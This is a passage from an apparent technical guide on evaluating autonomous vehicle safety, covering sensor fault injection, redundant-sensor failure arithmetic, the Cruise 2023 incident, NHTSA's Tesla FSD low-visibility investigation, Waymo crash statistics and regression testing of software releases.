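### Injecting faults into the sensors

In sensor fault injection, the evaluator corrupts the sensor data, in simulation or on a test vehicle, and observes how the whole system responds. The faults range from physical ones, such as a dirty lens, to data that arrives late or not at all.

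| Fault | How to create it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt on a lens | Blur or block part of the image, or smear a real lens | A pedestrian disappears as she passes behind the dirty patch |
| Glare | Add a low sun, or aim a strong lamp at the camera | The vehicle ahead vanishes into a white area |
| Late data | Delay one sensor by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds | Two sensors place the same object in different positions |
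| Frozen image | Repeat the last good frame | The road still looks clear after someone steps out |
| Missing data | Drop single frames, then a whole sensor | The planner treats a blank area as empty road |
| Shifted mounting | Rotate one camera by a fraction of a degree | Distant objects appear in the wrong lane |

A small delay in one part of the system can cause a large fault in another. If a car is travelling at 30 mph and a lidar reading arrives 0.2 seconds late but is stamped with the current time, a parked van ahead will appear 2.7 metres too far away. The camera still places the van correctly, so software that merges the two readings might report two vans, or judge both readings unreliable and discard them. A frozen camera is harder to notice, because it keeps sending the same sharp picture at the normal rate.

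Each fault should be tested at several severities and starting times, since a half-second gap does nothing on an empty street but may be fatal just as a pedestrian appears. Random timing wastes most tests. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model of the driving system to choose which faults to inject and when. In under four hours, their method found 561 faults that endangered safety, whereas several weeks of random injection found none.

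A painted brown patch only approximates mud, which also scatters light and blurs whatever is beside it. So the evaluator should photograph the same scene through a clean lens and a muddy one, and check that the patch lowers detection by about as much as the mud does.

### What two sensors are worth

If two sensors of different kinds each miss a pedestrian in 1 in 1,000 encounters, and their misses are independent, both will miss the pedestrian in 1 in a million encounters (0.001 × 0.001).

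Now assume that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that blinds both. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. The joint rate has two parts:

- misses with a shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 50 in a million
- separate misses that happen to coincide: 0.00095 × 0.00095 = 0.9 in a million

The total is about 51 in a million. The second sensor still prevents about 95% of the misses one sensor alone would have, but joint misses are about 50 times as common as they would be with independent sensors. The table shows how these figures change with the design.

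| Design | Pedestrians missed per million encounters |
|---|---|
| Two sensors, independent, vehicle brakes if either detects her | 1 |
| Two sensors, 5% of misses shared | 51 |
| Three sensors, 5% of misses shared by all three | 50 |
| Two sensors, 1% of misses shared | 11 |
| Two sensors, 5% of misses shared, vehicle brakes only if both detect her | About 1,950 |

A third sensor hardly helps if it is also affected by what makes the first two fail together. The setup in the last row is worse than either sensor alone, and a developer may arrive at it while trying to stop a vehicle from braking unnecessarily. Whether a second sensor adds safety therefore depends on the software that combines the two sensors' outputs.

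Some causes of joint failure are physical. Spray from a lorry can cover both a camera and a lidar, and dense fog weakens both. The sensors may also share a power supply, clock, mounting bracket or cleaning system. Other causes are in the software. A fusion model, which combines the sensor data into one picture of the scene, can fail on an object that every sensor recorded clearly. For example, if its training data contained few people lying in the road, it may not recognise one even when a lidar is added. It may also have learned to rely heavily on the camera, because the camera was nearly always right in the training data. The labels can also cause joint failures if the people who made them looked only at camera images and left out anyone not visible in them.

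An evaluator can measure the shared fraction instead of assuming it. In a million labelled encounters, two independent sensors with these miss rates should fail together about once, so 50 joint misses would point to a shared cause. A pedestrian whom every sensor missed would go unnoticed, so the labels have to come from another source, such as a roadside camera or later frames in which she becomes visible. Joint misses may also be almost absent on clear days and common in fog. An average would hide that difference, so the evaluator needs to repeat the calculation for each condition in the ODD.

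### San Francisco, 2023: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless vehicle operated by Cruise, then owned mainly by General Motors. The Cruise vehicle braked but hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise with the engineering consultancy Exponent, and published its report in January 2024.

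The vehicle had registered a collision but misread it as a side impact. Its software was designed to clear the traffic lane after a side impact. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. The vehicle finally stopped when a check on its wheels detected one turning at a different speed from the others. That wheel was on her leg, which caused the difference in speed.

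It is sensible for a vehicle to pull over after a minor side impact, because a stationary vehicle can block an ambulance, and to stay put after hitting a person. Both rules would have passed if tested separately. The danger arose when a perception error led the system to apply the wrong one. Evaluators therefore need scenarios in which the system's estimates of the contact point and the person's position differ from the actual ones. The extreme case is a person under the vehicle, where most sensors cannot detect them.

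The vehicle could also have been designed to wait when uncertain. A pedestrian was in front of it before the collision, and the system was not tracking her afterwards. A rule that forbids movement until somebody accounts for the missing person would have covered this case without requiring the system to classify the impact correctly. Such a rule would also leave more vehicles blocking lanes after harmless bumps.

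Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 to 100 million miles. For a fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's later did, that would mean one such collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

### Tesla: a system that did not notice it could not see

Software can also be designed to check whether the sensor data is still good enough for driving, which is called degradation detection. NHTSA is investigating this function in two Tesla driver assistance systems, FSD (Supervised) and the earlier FSD Beta.

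Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and developed its degradation detection as it moved to cameras alone. NHTSA had four crash reports when it opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one fatal and another causing an injury.

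In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, sun glare, dust or similar conditions had impaired the cameras, and Tesla's FSD either failed to detect this or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in similar surroundings in Tesla's responses, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So vehicle detection and the detection of impaired cameras failed in the same conditions. They are not independent safeguards if both depend on the same camera images.

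Tesla started work on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the vehicles had been running it, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. Even if it would have prevented all three, and the nine are a representative sample, the share of such crashes it would prevent could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA has doubts about both the original and updated systems, and is looking at six more recent incidents.

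Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles cannot be converted into a crash rate, because neither the total number of crashes nor the miles driven in glare or fog is known. The 3.2 million figure counts vehicles that have ever had the system active. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying every crash with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

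### Where the investigation stands, and Tesla's answer

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 requests, due on 12 August. In August the agency extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Those eight include the crash data, the changes Tesla made to reduce false detections, and material on an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after mid-October, describes the investigation as open, and neither a recall nor a closure appears to have followed.

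Tesla's reply does not appear to be public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents NHTSA had posted about the earlier investigation were redacted or were requests for redaction.

Tesla gave part of its answer in an April 2025 earnings call, where it claimed a breakthrough it calls direct photon counting. It said this eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. Judging by the name, the software appears to use the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. That could recover detail that processing had turned white, but not detail lost because dust or fog blocked the light before it reached the lens or because part of the sensor was already saturated. NHTSA has asked for the test results and for the software and hardware versions that have the feature. Without these, an outsider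 cannot tell whether the feature would have changed any of the nine crashes.

### Does the system know that it cannot see?

To test degradation detection, an evaluator first needs a measure of visibility that is independent of the system. The system's own confidence is a poor guide, because an evenly grey image can look like an empty road. On a track, the evaluator can place targets at known distances, introduce fog, dust or low-angle light, and record the point at which the perception system no longer detects the targets. The degradation detector should report a problem by that point.

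The test also has to count false alarms. In 100,000 minutes of driving, for example, there might be 100 in which the cameras cannot see well enough. One setting of the detector catches 95 of these bad minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of the good ones, which is 999 false alarms. Only about 9% of its alarms are real, and drivers will soon ignore them. A stricter setting cuts the false alarms to 100, so about 41% of its alarms are real, but it catches only 70 of the bad minutes. A developer who looks only at complaints about false alarms will prefer the stricter setting, even though it raises no alarm for 30 of the bad minutes instead of 5.

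NHTSA wants these counts of correct and false results for two versions of Tesla's detector, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also wants to know how much of their training and test data shows fog, glare or airborne dust, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. The list of unrecognisable conditions is the most useful to an evaluator, because the vehicle should be expected to fail tests in those conditions.

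### What it does next, and how soon a human knows

Recognising an obscured view is of little use if the vehicle carries on at the same speed. NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it appears, and how much time passes from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or hand over, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement. It also asks whether the vehicle brakes or steers at that point.

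How the system responds when its sensors fail can greatly change the distance a vehicle needs to stop. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 65 mph towards a stationary car when low sun blinds its cameras. The system takes 1.5 seconds to recognise the problem and alert the driver, who takes another 2.5 seconds to look up, understand and start braking. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the vehicle stops about 177 metres from where the cameras were blinded. If the system instead starts braking by itself after 1 second, the vehicle stops in about 89 metres. An alert one second before impact, when the stationary car is 29 metres away, would not help this driver, who needs 2.5 seconds to start braking.

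Hard braking on a motorway in fog is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not be able to see either. It is usually better to slow down gradually as visibility falls, well before the system can no longer detect what is ahead. Testers should therefore reduce visibility in steps and check that the vehicle slows down accordingly. A vehicle with no driver to alert has to pass on its own actions.

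For driver assistance, the alert needs testing on people. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked for its reasons and any study of the effect on drivers. A quieter alert may be reasonable if false alarms were frequent, but a driver looking elsewhere can miss it.

The 2.5 seconds assumed above also depend on the driver paying attention. In 2025 Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla that she was concerned a new function could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD and lead to over-reliance. The agency has since asked Tesla whether certain public claims, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", match what the system can do. After a Tesla hit a police car in a closed section of a California freeway in October 2026, the driver reportedly told investigators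 that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. An evaluator should measure how long ordinary owners take to respond after half an hour of uneventful driving, because professional test drivers who expect a fault will respond much faster.

### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Musk explained the removal of radar by saying that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio), and that people drive with eyes and a brain. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him and objects that a carmaker should use any technology that can perceive more than a human can.

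The noise argument has some merit. Radar can return a strong echo from a metal sign or a bridge, so a planner that relies on it may brake unnecessarily, while one that discounts it may ignore a stopped vehicle. The vehicles in Tempe and San Francisco both had radar and lidar, but their software made poor use of the recorded data. In the *Fail2Drive* experiment, TransFuser++ drove into a wall that its lidar could measure.

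Sun glare does not affect radar, and radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than visible light. Lidar shares this advantage mainly in glare, because fog and dust scatter laser light too, although Jalopnik credits it with the advantage in all three conditions. The nine crashes happened in conditions that weaken cameras in particular, and *Safe2Drive*'s camera-only model hit far more fixed objects in storms at night than one with lidar and radar, though the models differed in other ways. Tesla's published crash rates combine all kinds of weather, so they don't measure how the system performs in glare or fog.

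Careful drivers slow down when dazzled, which the comparison with human eyes leaves out. A camera-only vehicle could also slow down, if it recognises that it is dazzled. Its safety in poor visibility therefore depends heavily on degradation detection, the function that NHTSA doubts. The supervising driver is not a fully independent backup, because the sun that blinds the camera is usually in the driver's eyes too.

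This evidence does not prove that radar would have prevented the nine crashes, and NHTSA has not claimed that it would. The agency considers "Radar Saves Us" particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing, but the document's contents are not public, and its title alone is not evidence of how radar performs. A fair comparison would require training two versions of the same model on the same drives, one with radar and one without, then testing both in fog, dust and low sun and counting needless braking as well as missed vehicles.

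## Evidence from miles driven on public roads

Driving on public roads shows whether predictions from simulation and track tests hold in real traffic, with real sensors, and in situations that nobody thought to test. However, serious crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record is strong evidence about safety, and by then the developer has usually changed the software.

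### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, the probability of no deaths over that distance is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet with a rate above 3/n would therefore have more than a 95% chance of at least one death in n miles. So if there are no deaths in n miles, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

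*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to automated vehicles. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show a rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

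The number of miles required is inversely proportional to how often the event occurs. Measuring the event's rate, or showing an improvement on human drivers, requires many more miles.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, from a record with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
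| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, because the relative error of a count x is about 1.96 ÷ √x. A fleet reaches 96 crashes far sooner than 96 deaths. Large improvements are easier to detect than small ones, but a fleet that halved the death rate would still need to drive more than a billion miles to show it.

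### When the software keeps changing

The rule of three assumes a fixed rate, but the rate may change when a fleet receives new software every few weeks. In late 2025, Waymo's vehicles drove about 2 million miles a week, so a software version in service for 11 weeks would have driven about 22 million miles. If no one died in that time, the rule would put the upper limit on the version's fatality rate at 13.6 per 100 million miles, about twelve times the human rate that RAND used.

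The fleet has grown since then. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, or about 3.9 million a week. At 4 million miles a week, a version in use for 11 weeks would drive 44 million miles, and the limit would fall to 6.8 per 100 million, still six times the human rate. A single version would take 69 weeks to reach 275 million miles.

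Injury crashes are more useful for judging one version. At its average rate, Waymo has about 30 of them in 44 million miles, the distance it drives in 11 weeks. A version that doubled the rate would have about 59, far more than chance could explain. But Waymo has a serious-injury crash only about once in 90 million miles, so a version with ten times that rate would have only about five in 11 weeks, compared with about nine for human drivers over the same distance.

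Adding the miles driven by earlier software versions gives a tighter limit on the crash rate if all the versions have the same rate. If their rates differ, the combined rate understates the change. Suppose earlier software had one serious crash every 50 million miles over 250 million miles, and the new version has one every 10 million over its first 44 million. The combined rate is only about 60% higher than the earlier rate, although the new version's rate is five times as high.

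Waymo combines all its driverless miles across releases. It argues that dividing them by release would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up a growing share, and that studies of automatic emergency braking also combine products from several manufacturers. This is reasonable for Waymo's purpose of comparing its service as a whole with human driving. Whether the latest release is safe is a different question, which Waymo says it answers through separate checks before each release.

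Pooling miles from before and after a software update is easiest to defend when the update did not change driving behaviour, the roads and hardware stayed the same, and minor crashes are about as frequent as before. Retraining a model weakens the case for pooling, because it can change behaviour in situations the developer did not mean to affect. Even millions of miles on city streets are poor evidence about safety on freeways.

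Insurers use credibility weighting, which gives partial weight to less relevant experience. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to fleets whose operational design domain changes. Suppose a software version has driven 44 million miles, and an evaluator counts each of the 227 million miles driven by earlier versions as a quarter of a mile. That gives about 101 million effective miles, and if no deaths occurred in any of the miles driven, the upper limit on the death rate is about 3 per 100 million miles. The limit would be 1.1 if the earlier miles had full weight and 6.8 if they had none, so the result depends mostly on how similar the evaluator judges the versions to be.

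### Waymo's own figures

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison of its driverless vehicles with human drivers. The edition with data through June 2026 covers 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
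| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's percentages. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in charts, so the ranges in the table come from a Poisson calculation on the counts. This calculation ignores any error in the human rate.

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order, which covers every company operating automated vehicles on US roads. The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the areas where its vehicles drive most. Waymo did the analysis itself using peer-reviewed methods, and it releases the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

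The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on three crashes. Waymo takes the severity of each crash from police reports and marks it as unknown if it cannot get the report before publication. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

The table has no separate row for deaths because Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Waymo's total mileage is close to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there were no deaths and the system did not change over those miles.

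The reduction also varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404, and it had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes instead of 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, so it matters which vehicle hit the other.

### Checks by insurers and outside researchers

The main outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. The researchers started with 977 separate incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were far too minor to appear in police records, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the vehicle had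 not had expensive sensors and a well-known name.

The researchers counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas and years. The rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60 to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. Waymo supplied the mileage and presents the institute as a research partner, so the two are not wholly separate, but the researchers chose their own way of counting and still found a large difference.

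The study's results for smaller groups are much less certain. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, and the true figure could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. No deaths occurred, but at the human rate for those streets, Waymo would have been in only about 1.1 fatal crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had none about a third of the time.

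The study's data also allow a partial test of whether results from different years can be pooled. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but these rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes, respectively, so the difference could be due to chance. There is therefore no strong reason to separate the two years, though there are too few crashes to detect a moderate change.

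Insurance claims provide another measure. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than drivers overall. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%, when Waymo was compared with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment.

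### Disputes over the human benchmark

Automated fleets report nearly every contact, while NHTSA estimates that human drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for this. Without the correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployment or serious injuries.

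The choice of streets matters more. The table compares two estimates of how many human-driven vehicles are in injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction for unreported crashes | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

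The estimates agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's estimate is 3.6 times that of Teoh and colleagues, even without the correction. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where it drives most. The estimates may also cover different years.

Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles. That is 90% below its district-weighted benchmark but only 47% below the area-wide benchmark, or 64% if the area-wide figure is also corrected for unreported crashes. Weighting by district is the better method in principle, because robotaxis that operate mostly downtown should be compared with people who drive there. But any error in the estimated human mileage for those districts directly affects the result. Waymo's vehicles have fewer injury crashes under every version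 of the comparison, but the size of the advantage in San Francisco is much less certain.

Time of day is harder to match because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives a larger share of its miles at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison may understate its safety advantage.

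Some disagreements come from mismatched units. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the crashed-vehicle rate of 3.3.

### Who was at fault, and who was on board

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, which it regards as a legal question. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo vehicle was the main contributor to 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly to another 5. Waymo vehicles rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but this figure comes from only two crashes.

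Such judgements depend on accounts that the operators write. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint, Jang (2026) had a language model read the reports from all companies. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other, the model agreed only 7 times. Jang attributes this to the model following the operator's framing. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but an evaluator should use the contact points where they are recorded.

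Jang found that, in rear-end crashes above a certain severity, automated vehicles were the striking vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were the struck one (range 0.05 to 0.23), whereas the ratio for human drivers is 1. A low ratio could also mean that automated vehicles get hit more often, for instance because they brake abruptly. Teoh and colleagues recorded mileage, so their data can be used to test this. Per mile, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo vehicles 40% less often than into human-driven ones, with a range from 65% less to 3% more. There is therefore no sign that abrupt braking leads to more crashes, though the data do not settle the question.

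Empty vehicles also complicate the comparison, because about half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang found an injury in 28% of driverless crashes above the severity threshold and in 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. Among occupied driverless vehicles the share was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of that gap. Jang compared what happened once a crash had occurred, not how often crashes occurred, so the 42% does not apply to Waymo's lower injury rate. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

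### Tesla's supervised miles

In 2026, Tesla published part of the evidence behind the Netherlands' approval of FSD (Supervised), ahead of a possible October vote on approving the system across the EU. Tesla claims that a crash is 4.1 times less likely with the system than in manual driving, based on 100 million kilometres on public roads in the EU. It also reports 45% fewer serious crashes on motorways, 69% fewer on main roads, 50% fewer in cities and 40% fewer on minor roads, based on more than 3 billion kilometres driven in 2025.

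A reduction of 69% means 3.2 times fewer crashes, and 40% means 1.7 times fewer. The figure for every type of road is therefore less favourable than the headline figure of 4.1. The two datasets cover different crashes and probably different countries, so they do not contradict each other, but the headline figure should not be used in place of the figures for each type of road.

Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. Suppose easy roads have 1 crash per million miles and hard roads have 5, whoever is driving. If 90% of the system's miles are on easy roads, it has 1.4 crashes per million miles. If manual driving is split evenly between easy and hard roads, it has 3. The system then appears more than twice as safe even though it prevents no crashes. Separating the results by type of road removes some of this effect, but on the same type of road, drivers may still take over in heavy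 rain or at a confusing junction. The system's crash count also has to include crashes that happen just after a takeover.

Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the safety of the human and the system together. Suppose the system alone would crash 10 times per million miles and its driver prevents 95% of those crashes, leaving 0.5 per million miles. If manual driving has 2 crashes per million miles, supervised driving has a quarter of that rate, even though the system alone would crash five times as often as a human. To separate the two, Tesla would have to publish how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they had not.

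Tesla also reports that its engineering vehicles drove 1.6 million kilometres, about a million miles, without an at-fault crash. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles. Human drivers in the US cities that Teoh and colleagues studied were in about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, so this record cannot show that Tesla's vehicles are safer than human drivers. Trained staff were presumably supervising these vehicles as well.

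The company ran more than 230,000 scenario tests with a success rate of 98%, which it says held in rain, in fog and at night. The success rate does not distinguish between the roughly 4,600 failures, which might include both late lane changes and missed red lights. It also does not show how often each scenario occurs on the road or how many tests repeated the same junction. If one kind of situation made up 2% of the tests, the system could have failed in it every time and still had a success rate of 98%.

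### Near misses and disengagements as earlier signals

Near misses are common enough for a large fleet to estimate their rate within days. If a fleet brakes hard once every 10,000 miles, it must drive 960,000 miles to record the 96 events needed to estimate that rate to within 20%. Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than two days. Evaluators also count short times to collision, emergency swerves and very light contacts. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

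Fewer near misses may not mean fewer crashes. Tesla reports up to 81% less hard braking and up to 84% fewer automatic emergency stops with its system. The system may be anticipating hazards, but a vehicle that fails to detect a hazard also doesn't brake for it. The one-second braking delay in Uber's Tempe vehicle would have improved its hard-braking figures. A developer can test a near-miss measure by checking whether software versions or districts with more near misses later had more injury crashes.

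A disengagement occurs when the test driver or the system ends automated driving. Disengagement counts are easy to collect, but they are hard to compare because a company can lower its count by testing on quieter roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer also makes the testing more dangerous. Companies stop counting disengagements once they test without a driver in the vehicle.

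Disengagements are more informative if the developer works out what would have happened without them, a practice that Kalra and Paddock describe. If test drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles and simulation shows that 5 of those cases would have ended in a collision, the estimate is 50 avoided collisions per million miles. This estimate depends on how well the simulator reproduces the other road users, but it at least leaves out takeovers that were only precautionary.

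### What a good average can hide

Waymo issued its recalls for floods, closed freeway lanes and school buses while its injury rate was far below that of human drivers. The crash comparison was unlikely to reveal these problems because it excludes freeways and San Antonio, where the flood incident happened, and because a vehicle that passes a stopped school bus usually doesn't hit anyone.

The arithmetic is similar for any rare, repeated mistake. Suppose a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week meets a coned-off lane once every 5,000 miles and enters it 1% of the time. It makes this mistake eight times a week. If one entry in 500 injures a road worker, the mistake adds one injury crash every 250 million miles, which would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.674 per million miles. No crash-rate study could detect that difference, but counting encounters would reveal 8 failures in 800 each week.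 A fleet's record should therefore include failures per encounter for each class of situation, whether or not anyone was hurt.

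## Testing each software change and checking that a fix worked

Most of a fleet's crash record comes from software that the developer has since replaced, so each new version needs its own safety evidence. A regression is a behaviour that was acceptable in one version and is worse in the next, and regression testing means looking for regressions before a release. Engineers can use much the same methods to check whether a fix for a known fault worked.

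### Why mending one behaviour can spoil another

A learned model's responses to delivery vans, school buses and everything else depend on the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining the model on one kind of scene can therefore change what it does in others.

A toy model shows how this happens. It scores a large stopped vehicle by multiplying the strength of any flashing red light (from 0 to 1) by 2, then adding 1 for the large vehicle. The car waits if the score is at least 2. It keeps waiting behind delivery vans with flashing lights, so the developer retrains the model, which lowers the 1 to 0.4.

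| Scene | Strength of red light | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery van with flashing lights | 0.5 | 2.0, waits | 1.4, drives past |
| School bus in full view | 1.0 | 3.0, waits | 2.4, waits |
| School bus with lights partly hidden | 0.6 | 2.2, waits | 1.6, drives past |

The model no longer waits for the van and still passes a test with a school bus in full view, but it now drives past a bus whose lights are partly hidden. In a real model with millions of parameters, nobody can work out in advance which responses will change.

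A regression can also come from the interaction between two components. If engineers tuned a planner to the output of one prediction model, switching to a model that is more accurate on average may still make the vehicle drive worse, because the planner now receives values that were rare in its earlier input.

### From a new version to the whole fleet

A careful release has five steps:

1. The team runs the new version on a fixed regression set, which contains scenarios that earlier versions failed and others that every version must pass.
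2. It runs the old and new versions on the same larger set of scenarios and compares them one scenario at a time.
3. The new version runs silently in vehicles on the road. It receives live sensor data and calculates what it would do, while the current software or a human drives.
4. A small part of the fleet drives with the new version, then a larger part.
5. The team withdraws the version if it reaches limits that the team set before the release.

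The comparison in step 2 might give these results for 10,000 scenarios:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 40 | 60 |

Suppose a software change reduces the number of failed test scenarios from 100 to 90, but 30 of the scenarios that now fail used to pass. Someone has to review each of those 30, because the lower total doesn't justify releasing the software if, for example, 12 of them involve stopped school buses.

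Some of the 30 may be noise. If a model fails in 30% of runs of a scene, two runs will give different results 42% of the time, even with identical software. The team can run the old version twice to see how many results differ by chance, then repeat the doubtful scenarios many times with both versions.

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new version processes real traffic but does not control the vehicle, so it cannot cause harm. If the current software waits 30 seconds for a bus and the new version plans to set off after five, the log will record the disagreement. But the test is open-loop, meaning the new version's plans are never carried out, so it cannot show whether the new version would have stopped again when a child appeared. The disagreement also does not show which version was right.

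Staged release is a closed-loop test on real roads, so it needs strict limits. Suppose 5% of a fleet drives 200,000 miles with the new version in its first week, and the old version averaged one hard stop every 10,000 miles. At that rate, the team would expect 20 hard stops, and it might withdraw the new version at 30. The count would reach 30 about 2% of the time if the rate had not changed, and about 95% of the time if it had doubled.

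Such counts are no use for rare events. The cars might encounter only a handful of stopped school buses in the same week, so if a car passes an extended stop arm even once, the rollout should stop until engineers know the cause.

Withdrawal can mean returning to the previous version, which may bring back faults the new one had fixed. It can also mean narrowing the ODD, as Waymo (2026) did after its construction-zone incidents.

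### How a regression set wears out

A fixed set of test scenarios is good for checking that old faults have not returned. But once developers use the set to choose or tune the model, the failure rate measured on it becomes a poor estimate of how often the vehicle fails on the road.

Choosing the model with the fewest test failures can by itself make the reported failure rate too low. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate models, each of which would fail 2% of the time in fresh scenarios, and tests them all on the same 500 scenarios. Each model should fail about 10, but the count varies by chance, and the best of the 20 will typically fail only about five. The team releases that model and reports a failure rate of 1%, although its true rate is 2%, the same as the others.

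Adding every failed scenario to the training data can make the test set a less reliable measure of safety. If one of those scenarios involves a bus stopped at a junction, the model may learn that particular junction and bus. It then passes the whole test set but still fails when the bus stops on the other side of the road.

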